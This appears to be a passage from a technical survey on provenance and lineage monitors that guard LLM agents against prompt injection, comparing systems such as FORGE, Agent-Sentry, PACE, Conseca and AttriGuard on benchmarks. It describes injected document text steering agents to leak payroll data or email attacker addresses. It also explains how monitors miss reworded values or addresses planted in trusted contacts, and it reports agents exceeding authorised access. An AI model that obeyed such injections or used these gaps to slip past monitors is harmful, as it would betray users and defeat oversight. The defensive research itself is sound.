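Cui and colleagues tested 19 such properties 30 times each, and ContractWarden passed all 570 runs. They ran a fixed version of ActPlane once on each property. It passed nine, failed three and partly met four. It did not support two others, and the last worked differently. One reason ActPlane fell short was that it has no check at the moment of sending. The comparison favours ContractWarden, because the properties come from its own design and leave out rules about the order of events, such as running tests before a commit.

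The same researchers measured much higher overhead than ActPlane's designers had. On a physical machine, programs that did little except open, read and close files ran 36% to 62% slower with ContractWarden and 137% to 179% slower with ActPlane. Real LLM agents would slow down far less because they spend much of their time waiting for the model, though a program that searches thousands of files would slow down more.

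ContractWarden can't check whether the person chose well, and it ignores any file that nobody listed. It also has no list of permitted destinations, so an LLM agent that reads a `no_egress` payroll can no longer reach its own model if that model runs on another company's servers. Removing `no_egress` from the payroll does not restore the connection, because the process keeps the restriction. Having a helper program read the payroll doesn't avoid the problem either, because the agent's process receives the full restriction even if the helper sends back only the number of employees through a pipe.

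## False and missing dependencies, and finer-grained provenance

ContractWarden cuts an LLM agent off from the network even if the only payroll information a helper program has sent it is the number of employees. Other lineage monitors make similar errors because they treat anything a process has read as a possible influence on everything it does afterwards. In a program that runs for weeks, this links almost every output to almost every earlier input, a problem researchers call dependence explosion. An LLM agent can cause it within a single conversation.

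### Dividing a process into units

If a mail server reads and delivers 1,000 messages one after another, versioned nodes rule out false dependencies on later messages but not on earlier ones, because each version of the process descends from the previous one. In the graph, the tenth delivery therefore descends from ten messages and the last from all 1,000, so if the first message was an attack, every delivery appears to descend from it. In total, the graph connects 500,500 pairs of messages and deliveries, but only 1,000 of these are real dependencies.

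BEEP, which Lee, Zhang and Xu presented in 2013, divides such a process into smaller units. Most long-running programs have a loop that waits for a request and handles it. BEEP finds these loops in the compiled program and records when each iteration starts and ends. Each iteration gets its own node, so a delivery descends only from what its own iteration read. On the mail server, this would reduce the 500,500 pairs to 1,000. Lee and colleagues reported that BEEP avoided dependence explosion in every attack they studied and slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

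Units can also lose real dependencies. Suppose one iteration puts a message in a queue in memory, and a later iteration takes it out and delivers it. No system call connects the two, so BEEP also has to monitor the instructions that pass data between units. It finds these instructions by running the program on training inputs, so it can miss any that those inputs don't trigger.

MPI, a 2017 system by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, avoids the training. In the source code, a developer marks the data structures that represent a task, such as a browser tab, and MPI creates one unit per task instead of one per loop iteration. Ma and colleagues reported cleaner graphs and lower overhead than with loop-based units. But if a developer marks the wrong structure, a lineage rule may miss a leak.

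### One document in the model's context

An LLM agent also runs in a loop, but its iterations are not independent, because each model message may depend on everything earlier in the conversation. A new conversation can be treated as a new unit, but a single conversation cannot be divided further, so once the agent reads one untrusted document, every later action in that conversation counts as untrusted.

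How much harm this does depends on the rule. The earlier rule for run B blocked an email only if its lineage contained both untrusted and sensitive data. It would not stop hidden text from leading the agent to delete the user's files or pay a false invoice, because neither action needs sensitive data. FIDES, a system by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), labels data for integrity and confidentiality. It has a stricter rule than run B's, which forbids any consequential tool call from a context that contains untrusted content. A second rule forbids sending confidential data to a destination that isn't cleared for it.

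In run A, the contract is untrusted and sending an email is consequential, so the strict rule blocks Dana's summary, even though the user asked for it. If the user then asks the agent to book a meeting with Dana, the rule blocks that too, because the contract is still in the conversation.

The full FIDES system reduces this problem by hiding some tool results from the model until it needs them. If the model never receives the contract's text, that text can't influence its output. But the model in run A has to read the contract to summarise it.

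### A separate lineage for each argument

Argument-level provenance records where each argument of a tool call came from, instead of giving the whole call a single lineage. The two emails then look quite different:

| Argument of `send_email` | Source in run A | Source in run B |
|---|---|---|
| `to` | `contact` | `vendor` |
| `body` | `vendor` | `payroll` |

A rule can now allow text from an untrusted document in the body but refuse a recipient taken from one. It would let the summary go to Dana and block run B, even if nobody had labelled the payroll as sensitive.

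Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy of this kind for FORGE. Slightly shortened, its central Datalog rule is:

```
Deny(a) :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a),
           DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

`IsSink` identifies actions that send data somewhere. `Tainted` identifies actions with untrusted content in their whole-context lineage, which still includes everything the model had received by then. A destination is `Anchored` if it appears in the user's request or in a trusted record. If the call contains no destination, `DestValue` matches nothing and the rule can't apply. A second rule therefore denies tainted calls that leave a required destination empty. Another rule covers web requests, whose addresses can carry data out.

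An anchored destination doesn't show that the user wanted the action. Hidden text in a document could lead the agent to send Dana an insulting email, even if her address came from the company's contacts. The document would then influence the choice to send but not the recipient, much as in an implicit flow. The policy therefore also requires the user's request to call for that kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation.

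### The comparison on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues compared their policy with the FIDES rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an LLM agent does banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. In the attacked runs, tool results contain prompt injections. They used GPT-4o, in OpenAI's version of August 2024, and ran five sweeps, each with 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

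| Policy | Benign tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| no runtime policy | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| FIDES information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE argument-level policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies let through about the same small share of attacks, but the argument-level policy allowed the agent to complete almost twice as many tasks. Its benign utility was still 21 percentage points lower than with no runtime policy. The loss comes from refused actions in runs that contained no attack. The FIDES rules refused at least one action in 287 of the 485 benign runs, and the argument-level policy did so in 151.

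The benchmark counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even when those calls are blocked. Counting attacks as failures when every harmful call was blocked lowers the success rates to 0.3% for FIDES and 0.2% for FORGE. All the remaining successes came from a travel task in which the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent can do this in its final reply, without a tool call for the monitor to check.

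The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer provenance, because the argument-level policy also checks the user's request for which effects are allowed, and the FIDES policy does not. The researchers ran the FIDES rules inside FORGE without the FIDES planner that hides tool results, so the 33.2% doesn't measure the full FIDES system. The model is more than two years old, and newer models may follow injected instructions more or less often.

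### Agent-Sentry: sources reported by the model

FORGE's rule can search for an email address in the user's request, but it can't determine in general which parts of a conversation went into an argument. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) has the model supply this information. It adds fields to each tool's description in which the model must enter the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. It removes these fields before running the tool.

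The reports form a graph whose nodes are the user's request *u* and the tool calls *c₁* to *cₙ*. Each argument has a source set, which contains the request, earlier calls or both. An edge labelled with the argument's name runs from each source to the call that used it. The system also classifies each retrieval tool as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether outsiders can write what the tool returns.

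From this graph, Agent-Sentry counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to an argument. For an argument with source set *s*, the count is:

*depth(s) = the largest value of h(c) over all sources c in s*

Here *h(c)* is 1 plus the largest depth among *c*'s own arguments if *c* is an untrusted retrieval, and 0 otherwise. An empty source set has depth 0.

Suppose `read_file` counts as untrusted and the contacts tool as trusted. In run A, Dana's address has depth 0. The body has depth 1, because it came from the contract and the user supplied the contract's file name. In run B, the outside address came from the contract and has depth 1. The body came from `payroll.csv`, and the agent took that file name from the contract, so the body has depth 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an injection has passed through several documents.

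Any trusted source resets the count to zero, even when the data it returns came from an attacker. If hidden text leads the agent to save an attacker's address in the contacts, a later lookup returns that address with depth 0. Agent-Sentry would have to catch the earlier action that saved the address.

The depth is one of 17 features that a classifier uses to allow a call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. If a call is ambiguous, the system checks its arguments against a list of values seen in earlier harmless runs. If a value is new or its source can't be verified, a second language model compares the call with the user's request. A simpler version replaces the classifier with combinations of hand-written tests.

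One of the benchmark's attacks shows Agent-Sentry's advantage over a plain list of permitted recipients. A user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but an injection leads it to email a colleague called Lily. Lily is a legitimate recipient in other tasks, so the list can't block this email without breaking those tasks. Agent-Sentry marks the call as ambiguous because her address came from an untrusted tool result. The second model then blocks the call because it finds no request for an email.

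### How well Agent-Sentry generalizes

Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system by replaying recorded runs and checking which ones it would allow. On their own benchmark, the version with the trained classifier allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The second model had to judge only 3.1% of actions.

The results were worse on tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. When the classifier was trained only on runs from the new benchmark, it allowed 64.4% of harmless runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. The version with hand-written tests allowed 79.1% and blocked 95.0%. The paper's headline result of 95.1% and 94.3% comes from testing rules on the same runs they were fitted to, so it is a poor guide to performance on new tasks.

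Much of the drop comes from how users phrase their tasks. In the new benchmark, users often give a recipient or account number themselves. In AgentDojo, a typical user asks the agent to read `payments.txt` and pay the bill, so the account number comes from a file that an outsider may have written. An injected account number would have the same source, so argument-level provenance can't distinguish it from the legitimate one.

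The second language model, used alone with a carefully tuned prompt, allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks on the new benchmark. With an untuned prompt, it allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. The provenance checks therefore added little accuracy over the tuned model on this benchmark, but they cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds. They also reduce how often the system relies on a model that an attacker might mislead.

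### PACE: matching arguments to earlier values

Agent-Sentry's edges are only as reliable as the model that reports them. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds edges without relying on such reports. Just before a tool call runs, PACE freezes the call's arguments so that the agent can't change them during the check. It then compares each argument with the live values, which the user and earlier tools have supplied. If the argument matches one, PACE reuses the matching node, and the call inherits that value's history. Otherwise, it creates a new node.

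The monitor then runs two checks. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect of the call. If it finds one, it looks for the lowest-weight set of edges that would close every such route if removed. The monitor can remove only the pending call's edges, because it can't undo what has already happened, so in practice it usually blocks the call.

The effect check ignores these routes and tests whether the user's request authorises what the call would do, including its recipient, the resources it uses and its cost. PACE takes this authority only from the user's message, so text in a document can't extend it.

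The two checks can give different results for run A. PACE treats tool results as untrusted, so the path check may block the email because Dana's address came from the contacts tool. The effect check can approve the same email because the user asked for it. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the effect check's approval can override the path check's block. They also define a stricter version and prove that it prevents an unsafe route from completing if the graph represents every step of that route. They did not test the stricter version on the benchmarks.

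### When the model rewords a value

Both systems compare text at some point, so rewording can make them miss a dependency. Suppose the contract's hidden text gives the attacker's address as "audit at ledger-check dot example", and the model writes `audit@ledger-check.example` in the tool call. That string doesn't appear in the contract.

In Agent-Sentry, the graph still has the right edge if the model names the contract as the source. If the model names the user's request instead, the search for the address in untrusted documents finds no match that would contradict that claim. Other features may still mark the call as suspicious, because the address doesn't appear in the request either. In PACE, the address matches no live value and gets a new node with no link to the contract. The effect check should still refuse the call, because the user never authorised that recipient.

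A reworded secret is harder to catch. Suppose the user wants an email sent to the supplier, and the model includes a salary from the payroll, writing "fifty-two thousand" where the file has 52,000. The recipient is legitimate, so only the body can reveal the leak:

| Form of the salary in the body | Agent-Sentry's text search | PACE's search for protected values |
|---|---|---|
| the figure 52,000 inside a longer message | misses it, because the whole body must appear in the source | finds it if the figure is registered as protected |
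| the same figure in a supported encoding | misses it | finds it |
| "fifty-two thousand" | misses it | misses it |

Agent-Sentry looks for the entire argument inside an earlier document, which works for an address but seldom for an email's text. PACE instead looks for registered secrets inside the argument and can undo a fixed set of encodings. Li and colleagues state that this set does not include paraphrase, translation or splitting a value into pieces.

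Agent-Sentry therefore depends on the model's report for the email body, and its list of known values excludes free text. PACE could allow the email if its other checks find no violation. FORGE's whole-context edges would connect the email to the payroll no matter how the model worded the salary. A company can use argument-level provenance for recipients and account numbers and whole-context lineage for secrets, though whole-context lineage will still block some harmless emails.

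Even a graph with no missing edges would not stop every leak, because a refusal can itself convey information to anyone who observes it.

### Newer models on AgentDojo

The experiments with PACE also provide AgentDojo results for models much newer than GPT-4o. For each model, the table gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks and the benchmark's utility score:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, PACE | Utility, undefended | Utility, PACE |
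|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

These figures show that an agent built on a newer model can still fail without a monitor. They don't show that GPT-5.6-luna is easier to attack than GPT-4o, because FORGE's figures come from a single type of attack, while these come from whichever group worked best.

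Li and colleagues also searched for attacks adapted to the defence. In 30 cases where the attacker wanted something the user hadn't authorised, the search succeeded 21 times without PACE and never with it. With so few cases, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11% with PACE.

A further experiment tested the two checks separately, using Qwen on a smaller set of cases. On AgentDojo, the path check alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero but cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack and kept utility at 64.6%. Most of PACE's practical value on AgentDojo therefore came from comparing actions with the user's request, and little came from the graph.

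Matching values made the graph finer, but records from AgentDyn show that many false dependencies remained. The path check flagged at least one edge for cutting in 5,842 of 6,647 guarded calls, or 88%. The agent remained useful only because the effect check could restore blocked calls, and even then its utility on this set was 33.3%, half the undefended agent's 66.7%.

### Labels with probabilities

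The rules so far treat each label as either present or absent, but labels often come from a classifier that makes mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the classifier's uncertainty and using it to calculate how likely an action is to break the policy.

In their example, a policy forbids outside requests that depend on any message containing a company's secrets. One request depends on two messages, and a classifier estimates their probabilities of containing secrets at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message treats both as harmless and allows the request. But the probability that at least one contains a secret may be well above 0.5.

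The exact chance depends on how the two cases are related. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If they never occur together, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The monitor usually can't tell how they are related, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound that holds for every possible relationship. Here the bound is 0.70, so a monitor with a limit of 0.5 blocks the request.

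The exact worst case is harder to calculate for longer histories because it depends on every combination of uncertain facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The proposed method uses only the probability of each fact and how each pair of facts varies together. Its result may be higher than the true worst case but never lower. Let *R* be the true probability of a violation, *R′* the calculated bound and *τ* the company's limit. Since *R* ≤ *R′*, any action with *R′* ≤ *τ* also has *R* ≤ *τ*.

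This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities supplied. For a redaction tool, Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing it and using a statistical upper limit on its failure rate. A tool that never fails in 100 independent tests could still fail up to 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. If an email depends on ten documents that the tool has redacted, the chance of at least one failure could be almost 30%. In a long lineage, many small risks can therefore add up to more than the allowed risk, and a strict monitor will again block harmless work.

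The method also assumes that attackers can't change how often the tools fail. This is reasonable for a classifier that reads only trusted files or withstands the changes an attacker can make. It is doubtful for one that reads `vendor.pdf`, because the supplier can reword the text until the classifier misses it. The true risk could then exceed the calculated bound. The method doesn't help with missing edges either, because a source with no path to the email adds nothing to the calculated probability.

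## Which properties of intent a lineage rule can express

Even if a company's provenance graph had no missing edges, false edges or wrong labels, Dana would still receive the wrong notice period in run C, where the LLM agent read a contract with thirty days' notice and wrote ninety. The email went to the right person and came from the right document, but it wasn't what the user wanted.

A property is intent-relative if its truth depends on what the user or operator wanted as well as on which events occurred. A company can write some of these properties as lineage rules. Others need a judgement from outside the graph, and some cannot be expressed however good the graph is.

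### Two runs with the same graph

Let G(r) be the labelled graph that the monitor has recorded for run r when it decides on the pending action. A lineage rule is a function q from this graph to "allow" or "block". It follows that:

*if G(r₁) = G(r₂), then q(G(r₁)) = q(G(r₂))*

Two graphs count as equal here if their nodes match one to one, with the same labels, edges and pending action. If r₁ and r₂ have equal graphs but a property holds in r₁ and fails in r₂, no rule that depends only on the graph can enforce exactly that property, because it would have to allow r₁ and block r₂.

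Runs A and C are such a pair, so any lineage rule either sends both summaries or holds both back.

The argument does not depend on the query language or the running time, so moving from SPARQL to Datalog wouldn't help, and neither would giving the query more time. Before writing a rule, policy authors can look for an acceptable run and an unacceptable one that would leave the same graph. If they find such a pair, they need a different kind of check, or they have to accept a stricter rule that blocks both. For example, the company could hold every summary of an outside contract until someone has read it, which would catch run C but also delay run A.

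### Putting the text into the nodes

One reply is that the graph was too poor. If the nodes also stored the text of the contract and the draft, the graphs of runs A and C would differ. This is true, and the monitor FORGE already lets a Datalog rule call outside functions, for instance to process text. A rule for this case might be:

```
Deny(a) :- Send(a), DependsOn(a, d), Draft(d),
           DependsOn(d, c), Contract(c),
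           notice_days(d) != notice_days(c).
```

If `notice_days` extracts 90 from the draft and 30 from the contract, the rule blocks run C. The lineage part finds the contract behind the draft, and the function extracts the notice period from each. But the function covers only notice periods, so a summary that gets the notice period right and confuses which party pays for damage would pass. To catch every such mistake, the function would have to compare the meaning of the two texts.

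The company could store the result of that comparison as a label, `faithful`, on the draft. "Send only drafts labelled faithful" is a lineage rule, and it distinguishes the two runs. Its reliability then depends on who assigns the label. The model that wrote "ninety" may well approve its own summary. A second model might catch the mistake, but it can also be wrong, and it must read text that an attacker may have written. A person can compare the documents, but that takes much of the time the user hoped to save.

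The graph can still record such a judgement. If a person approves `draft1` and the agent then rewrites it as `draft2`, a rule can require that the version sent is the one approved. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call a claim that derives from a source but isn't supported by it an "attributable hallucination". Run C's notice period fits that description, but someone has to compare the texts before the graph can record that support is missing.

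Some pairs of runs have identical records, even with all the text included, although the users wanted different things. Sequeira and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests from what Agent-Sentry defends against, and their example is "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. Suppose one user types this and means the electricity bill, while another means the phone bill. If the agent pays the phone bill in both runs, only the second user gets what they wanted, but no label computed from the record can distinguish the runs. The agent has to ask which bill the user means, and the answer then becomes a new node in the graph.

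### Nine properties

The table below sorts nine properties by whether a lineage rule can express them:

| Property | Expressible? | Rule, or reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient came from the user | yes | block a send whose `to` argument does not descend from the user's request |
| The agent deletes only files created in this session | yes | block a deletion unless this session generated the file's first version |
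| Approval preceded access | yes | block an access unless an approval for it is among its ancestors |
| The user asked for this effect | with a trusted judgement | block the effect unless a trusted parser or person has found it in the request |
| This text is no longer sensitive | with a trusted judgement | block a send unless an authorised person or tool has declassified this version |
| The summary is faithful | no | correct and incorrect summaries can have the same sources |
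| The action served the stated purpose | no | the same actions can serve different purposes |
| The agent omitted no needed step | no | an omitted step leaves no node, and the graph does not list what the task needed |
| A permitted action was not excessive for the task | no | necessary and excessive actions can have the same sources and permissions |

The deletion rule shows how much can depend on a detail of the graph:

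```
Deny(a) :- Delete(a, f), not CreatedHere(f).
CreatedHere(f) :- FirstVersion(f, v),
                  wasGeneratedBy(v, act), InSession(act).
```

In a versioned graph, every edit generates a new version. If the rule accepted any version from this session, the agent could add a space to one of the user's old files and then delete the file. The rule therefore has to check that the file's first version came from this session.

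For approvals, Palumbo and colleagues give a one-line rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

`HasApproval` must itself check that the approval covers this call and came from someone entitled to give it. Another policy requires a security check before VS Code's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, can push code.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested access rules of this kind on MALADE, a system in which several LLM agents look for harmful effects of medicines. When only the prompt restricted them, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses to data from the FDA, the US drug regulator, in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and the system's answers were correct in all 15 trials.

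All three expressible rules work because someone has translated an intent into a fact about origin or order. That translation can be wrong for a particular task. For example, a user who says "clear out last year's drafts" wants the agent to delete old files, but the deletion rule would stop it.

### Rules that need a trusted judgement

FORGE's policy for an airline's customer-service agent contains this rule, slightly shortened:

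```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "book_reservation"),
           tool_arg(a, "total_baggages") > 0,
           not UserRequestedBags().
```

The rule stops the agent from adding bags that the customer didn't ask for. The Datalog part is exact, but `UserRequestedBags` has to interpret the conversation. If a customer writes "same as last time", the function could return the wrong answer, and the rule would enforce it.

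Such rules can still help agents complete tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested their policies on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With FORGE enforcing the policies, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned feedback so the agent could try again.

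Declassification needs a judgement about content. A graph can record that a redaction tool processed the payroll, but not that the output is harmless. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for LLM agents, relies on human approval for each release. An approval covers one payload, one recipient and particular versions of the sources, and it expires after one use or at a deadline. The source keeps its label, so the next email needs a new approval. If the person misses a salary in the text, the system will send it, but the agent can't use the same approval to send a different text.

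### Omitted steps and excessive actions

A monitor can't force an agent to finish a task, because finishing is a liveness property. If someone has listed the necessary steps, a rule can hold back the last action until the others are complete, as in "run the tests before committing". Steps that nobody listed are harder to enforce. Suppose `vendor.pdf` has an annex in a separate file that changes the notice period, and the agent never opens it. The graph contains only what the agent read, so it looks just like run A's, where there is no annex.

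A lineage rule can also fail to stop an agent from doing more than the user asked. If a user asks the agent to delete the temporary files from this session and keep the report, the deletion rule still lets it delete the report, because the agent created that in the same session too. A limit on the number of deletions would help only if the person who set it knew how many the task required.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A lineage rule can check the part of that scope that someone has written down as permitted sources, targets and approvals, but not whether a permitted action went further than the task required.

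### When one log fits two purposes

Privacy laws dealt with purpose long before LLM agents existed. For example, a hospital may use medical records for treatment but not for gossip. Several early enforcement methods assigned purposes in advance. One gave each role a purpose and let people in that role open records with a matching purpose. Another, by Hayati and Abadi, was close to a lineage rule. It labelled both data and code with purposes and rejected any program in which data could flow to code with a different label.

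Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) object in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* that these methods assume the labels are given and offer no way to determine them. They propose that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

They model planning as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. The reward r(s, a) measures how much action *a* in state *s* serves the purpose. A strategy σ chooses an action for every state, and its value is:

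*V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)*

Here t(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal strategy has the highest possible value in every state. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude strategies with redundant actions, such as sending a record again after the diagnosis, when no reward remains.

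In their example, a physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He takes an X-ray, which shows the problem clearly with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, he can send the patient's record to his practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. For the purpose of treatment, a diagnosis is worth 12. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the practice earns 9 whenever a diagnosis follows its test:

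| X-ray | Action | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | diagnose at once | 12 | 0 |
| clear | send the record, then diagnose | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| unclear | send the record | 8.64 | 6.48 |
| unclear | stop | 0 | 0 |

(In the original example, the practice earns the 9 when it receives the record. A physician who planned only for profit would then skip the diagnosis as redundant, so the log below would not fit that purpose.)

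If the log shows a clear X-ray followed by a referral, the auditor has found a violation. A physician planning for treatment would have diagnosed at once, since 12 is more than 10.8. If the log shows an unclear X-ray, a referral and a diagnosis, the log fits both purposes, because the two plans differ only in what the physician would have done with a clear X-ray, and this log doesn't contain one.

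Let B be the set of behaviours that could have produced the log, and N(p) the set that an optimal plan for purpose p could produce. If B and N(treatment) don't overlap, the physician broke the rule "only for treatment". If they do, the auditor still can't conclude that he obeyed it, because B may overlap with N(profit) too. Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance with such a rule "practically impossible", and had written in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) that the auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action". Compliance with a prohibition can be easier to prove, because if B and N(profit) don't overlap, the referral was not for profit.

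*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) proposes a different test, in which the system checks that the user is allowed to perform the action for the stated purpose and that the purpose can be achieved. This exposes a false claim when the stated purpose can't be achieved. It wouldn't help with the unclear X-ray, where treatment and profit are both achievable.

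Although Tschantz and colleagues accept that a physician whose log fits treatment has done the right things, even if for the wrong reasons, people also consider a person's goal when they judge purpose. A survey with 187 valid responses described a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with a specialist, who then treated the patient successfully. The hospital's policy allowed sharing only for treatment. When the case worker's sole goal was treatment, 97% said that she had obeyed the policy, compared with 24% when her sole goal was to cut costs. The record transfer and the outcome were the same in both versions. The questions did draw attention to her plan, which may have made people give it more weight.

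The method would be hard to use on an LLM agent because someone would have to model everything the agent could do and how well each action served each purpose. With a model of 16,250 states, one audit took between 261 seconds and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. A language model may also choose a poor action by mistake, so a log that doesn't fit the user's purpose doesn't necessarily mean the model was pursuing another one. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), by Tschantz and colleagues, extends the account from actions to the use of information, but it still requires a model of planning.

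### A policy fixed before the run

The graph doesn't contain the user's intent, so FORGE relies on a policy that someone writes before the agent starts. Palumbo and colleagues assume that this policy states the intended behaviour correctly. If the policy permits a harmful action, the monitor permits it too, and if the policy's author forgot a condition, nothing at run time can recover it.

People can examine a fixed policy before it takes effect. An analysis tool can look for rules that contradict each other or that another rule makes redundant. But few users write Datalog, so FORGE can have a language model translate their instructions, and the translation may drop a clause or add one. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. If the instruction is "never send payroll data outside, except to our accountant",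 a translation without the exception would fail the first check. Neither check would detect an exception the user forgot to state, such as one for the tax office.

A fixed policy also has to suit every task. Forwarding a security report is right if the user has asked the agent to deal with urgent messages, and wrong if the user only wanted them sorted into folders. Someone writing the policy in advance can allow forwarding in both cases, block it in both, or try to list the circumstances that distinguish them.

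### A policy written for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, gives this model the request and some trusted context, such as file names and the user's list of email addresses. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable and why. An ordinary program then checks each action against the policy. The model that writes the policy never reads incoming emails or the contents of files, so a prompt injection there can't change the rules.

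One example is the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent". The resulting policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send email only from Alice, the user, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. These rules are specific to the task, but they still replace what Alice wants with something a program can test. A reply with the subject "Server down" would fail the test, however urgent the matter was.

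Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on 20 office tasks:

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| none | 14.0 |
| fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 |

The researchers also planted an email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. They wrote the test tasks themselves and call the results preliminary.

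A policy written by a model has two fundamental limitations. It can be no better than the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The model also can't predict actions that depend on data it isn't allowed to read. For example, if the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to write the policy without seeing the email.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds two objections. First, Conseca's guarantee depends on the model that writes the policy being safe. Second, because Conseca checks one action at a time, a hijacked agent could work out what the policy allows and combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. Tsai and Bagdasarian had acknowledged this second problem, noting that a flood of emails is harmful even when each email is harmless.

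Lineage can close part of that gap. If the agent copies the payroll to `notes.txt` and emails the copy, a policy that checks each call's arguments might accept both steps, whereas a lineage rule would block the email. The two methods could work together, with a model deciding which sources and recipients suit the task and lineage rules enforcing that decision across many steps. The rules would then also enforce any mistake the model made in understanding the task.

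### Repeating a step with weakened inputs

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test each tool call by asking whether the model would still propose it if outside text had less power to direct it. They don't ask the model for its reasons, because a hijacked model can invent a justification. Their system works as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call in the normal way.
2. The system prepares several versions of the earlier tool results. Each keeps information the task needs but weakens text that could act as an instruction, some more strongly than others.
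3. The model repeats the step with these versions. The earlier actions stay as they were, so that small differences in planning don't build up.
4. The system compares the new calls with the original by meaning, not word for word. If the original call doesn't survive, the system blocks it.

The system weakens the outside text instead of deleting it because the agent often needs it, as in run A.

Rerunning a step can distinguish between runs with the same provenance graph. Suppose one user asks for a summary of a contract and an email to Dana. Another asks only for the summary, but hidden text in the contract requests the email. Both graphs contain a request, an untrusted contract, Dana's address from the contacts, a draft and a send. If the step is rerun with the contract's influence weakened, the email should remain in the first case and disappear in the second. This evidence comes from the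 rerun, which a graph of past events doesn't include.

He and colleagues tested four language models on two benchmarks, including AgentDojo. No fixed attack succeeded, and the agents completed about 3% fewer harmless tasks. The method used roughly twice as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. CaMeL, which plans its actions before it reads any outside data, also stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced utility by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens.

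AttriGuard did less well when attackers knew the defence and could adapt to it. On Gemini 2.5, 6.6% of these attacks succeeded against it. Other defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through 29.5% to 82.0%. The AttriGuard paper states that the method is not provably robust, because the model still reads outside text while it plans.

They also exclude requests that leave the decision entirely to data the agent reads. If a user says "complete the to-do list in this file" and an attacker can edit the file, the attacker only has to add an item. Requests that leave only part of the decision to such data remain in scope. For example, a user might tell the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page's content may then determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack.

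Run C would probably pass this test. The user's request is enough to produce an email to Dana, and the wrong notice period came from the model's mistake, not from an instruction in the contract. A call that passes is supported by the user's request but may still carry it out badly.

### Recording causes without inferring reasons

Zhang's Agent libOS separates permission to perform an operation, permission for data to reach a recipient, and evidence of what happened. It does not try to infer why a model acted. An action that sends data outside needs both permissions, and evidence can't replace either. For example, a record that the agent emailed Dana the payroll last week with approval doesn't authorise sending it again.

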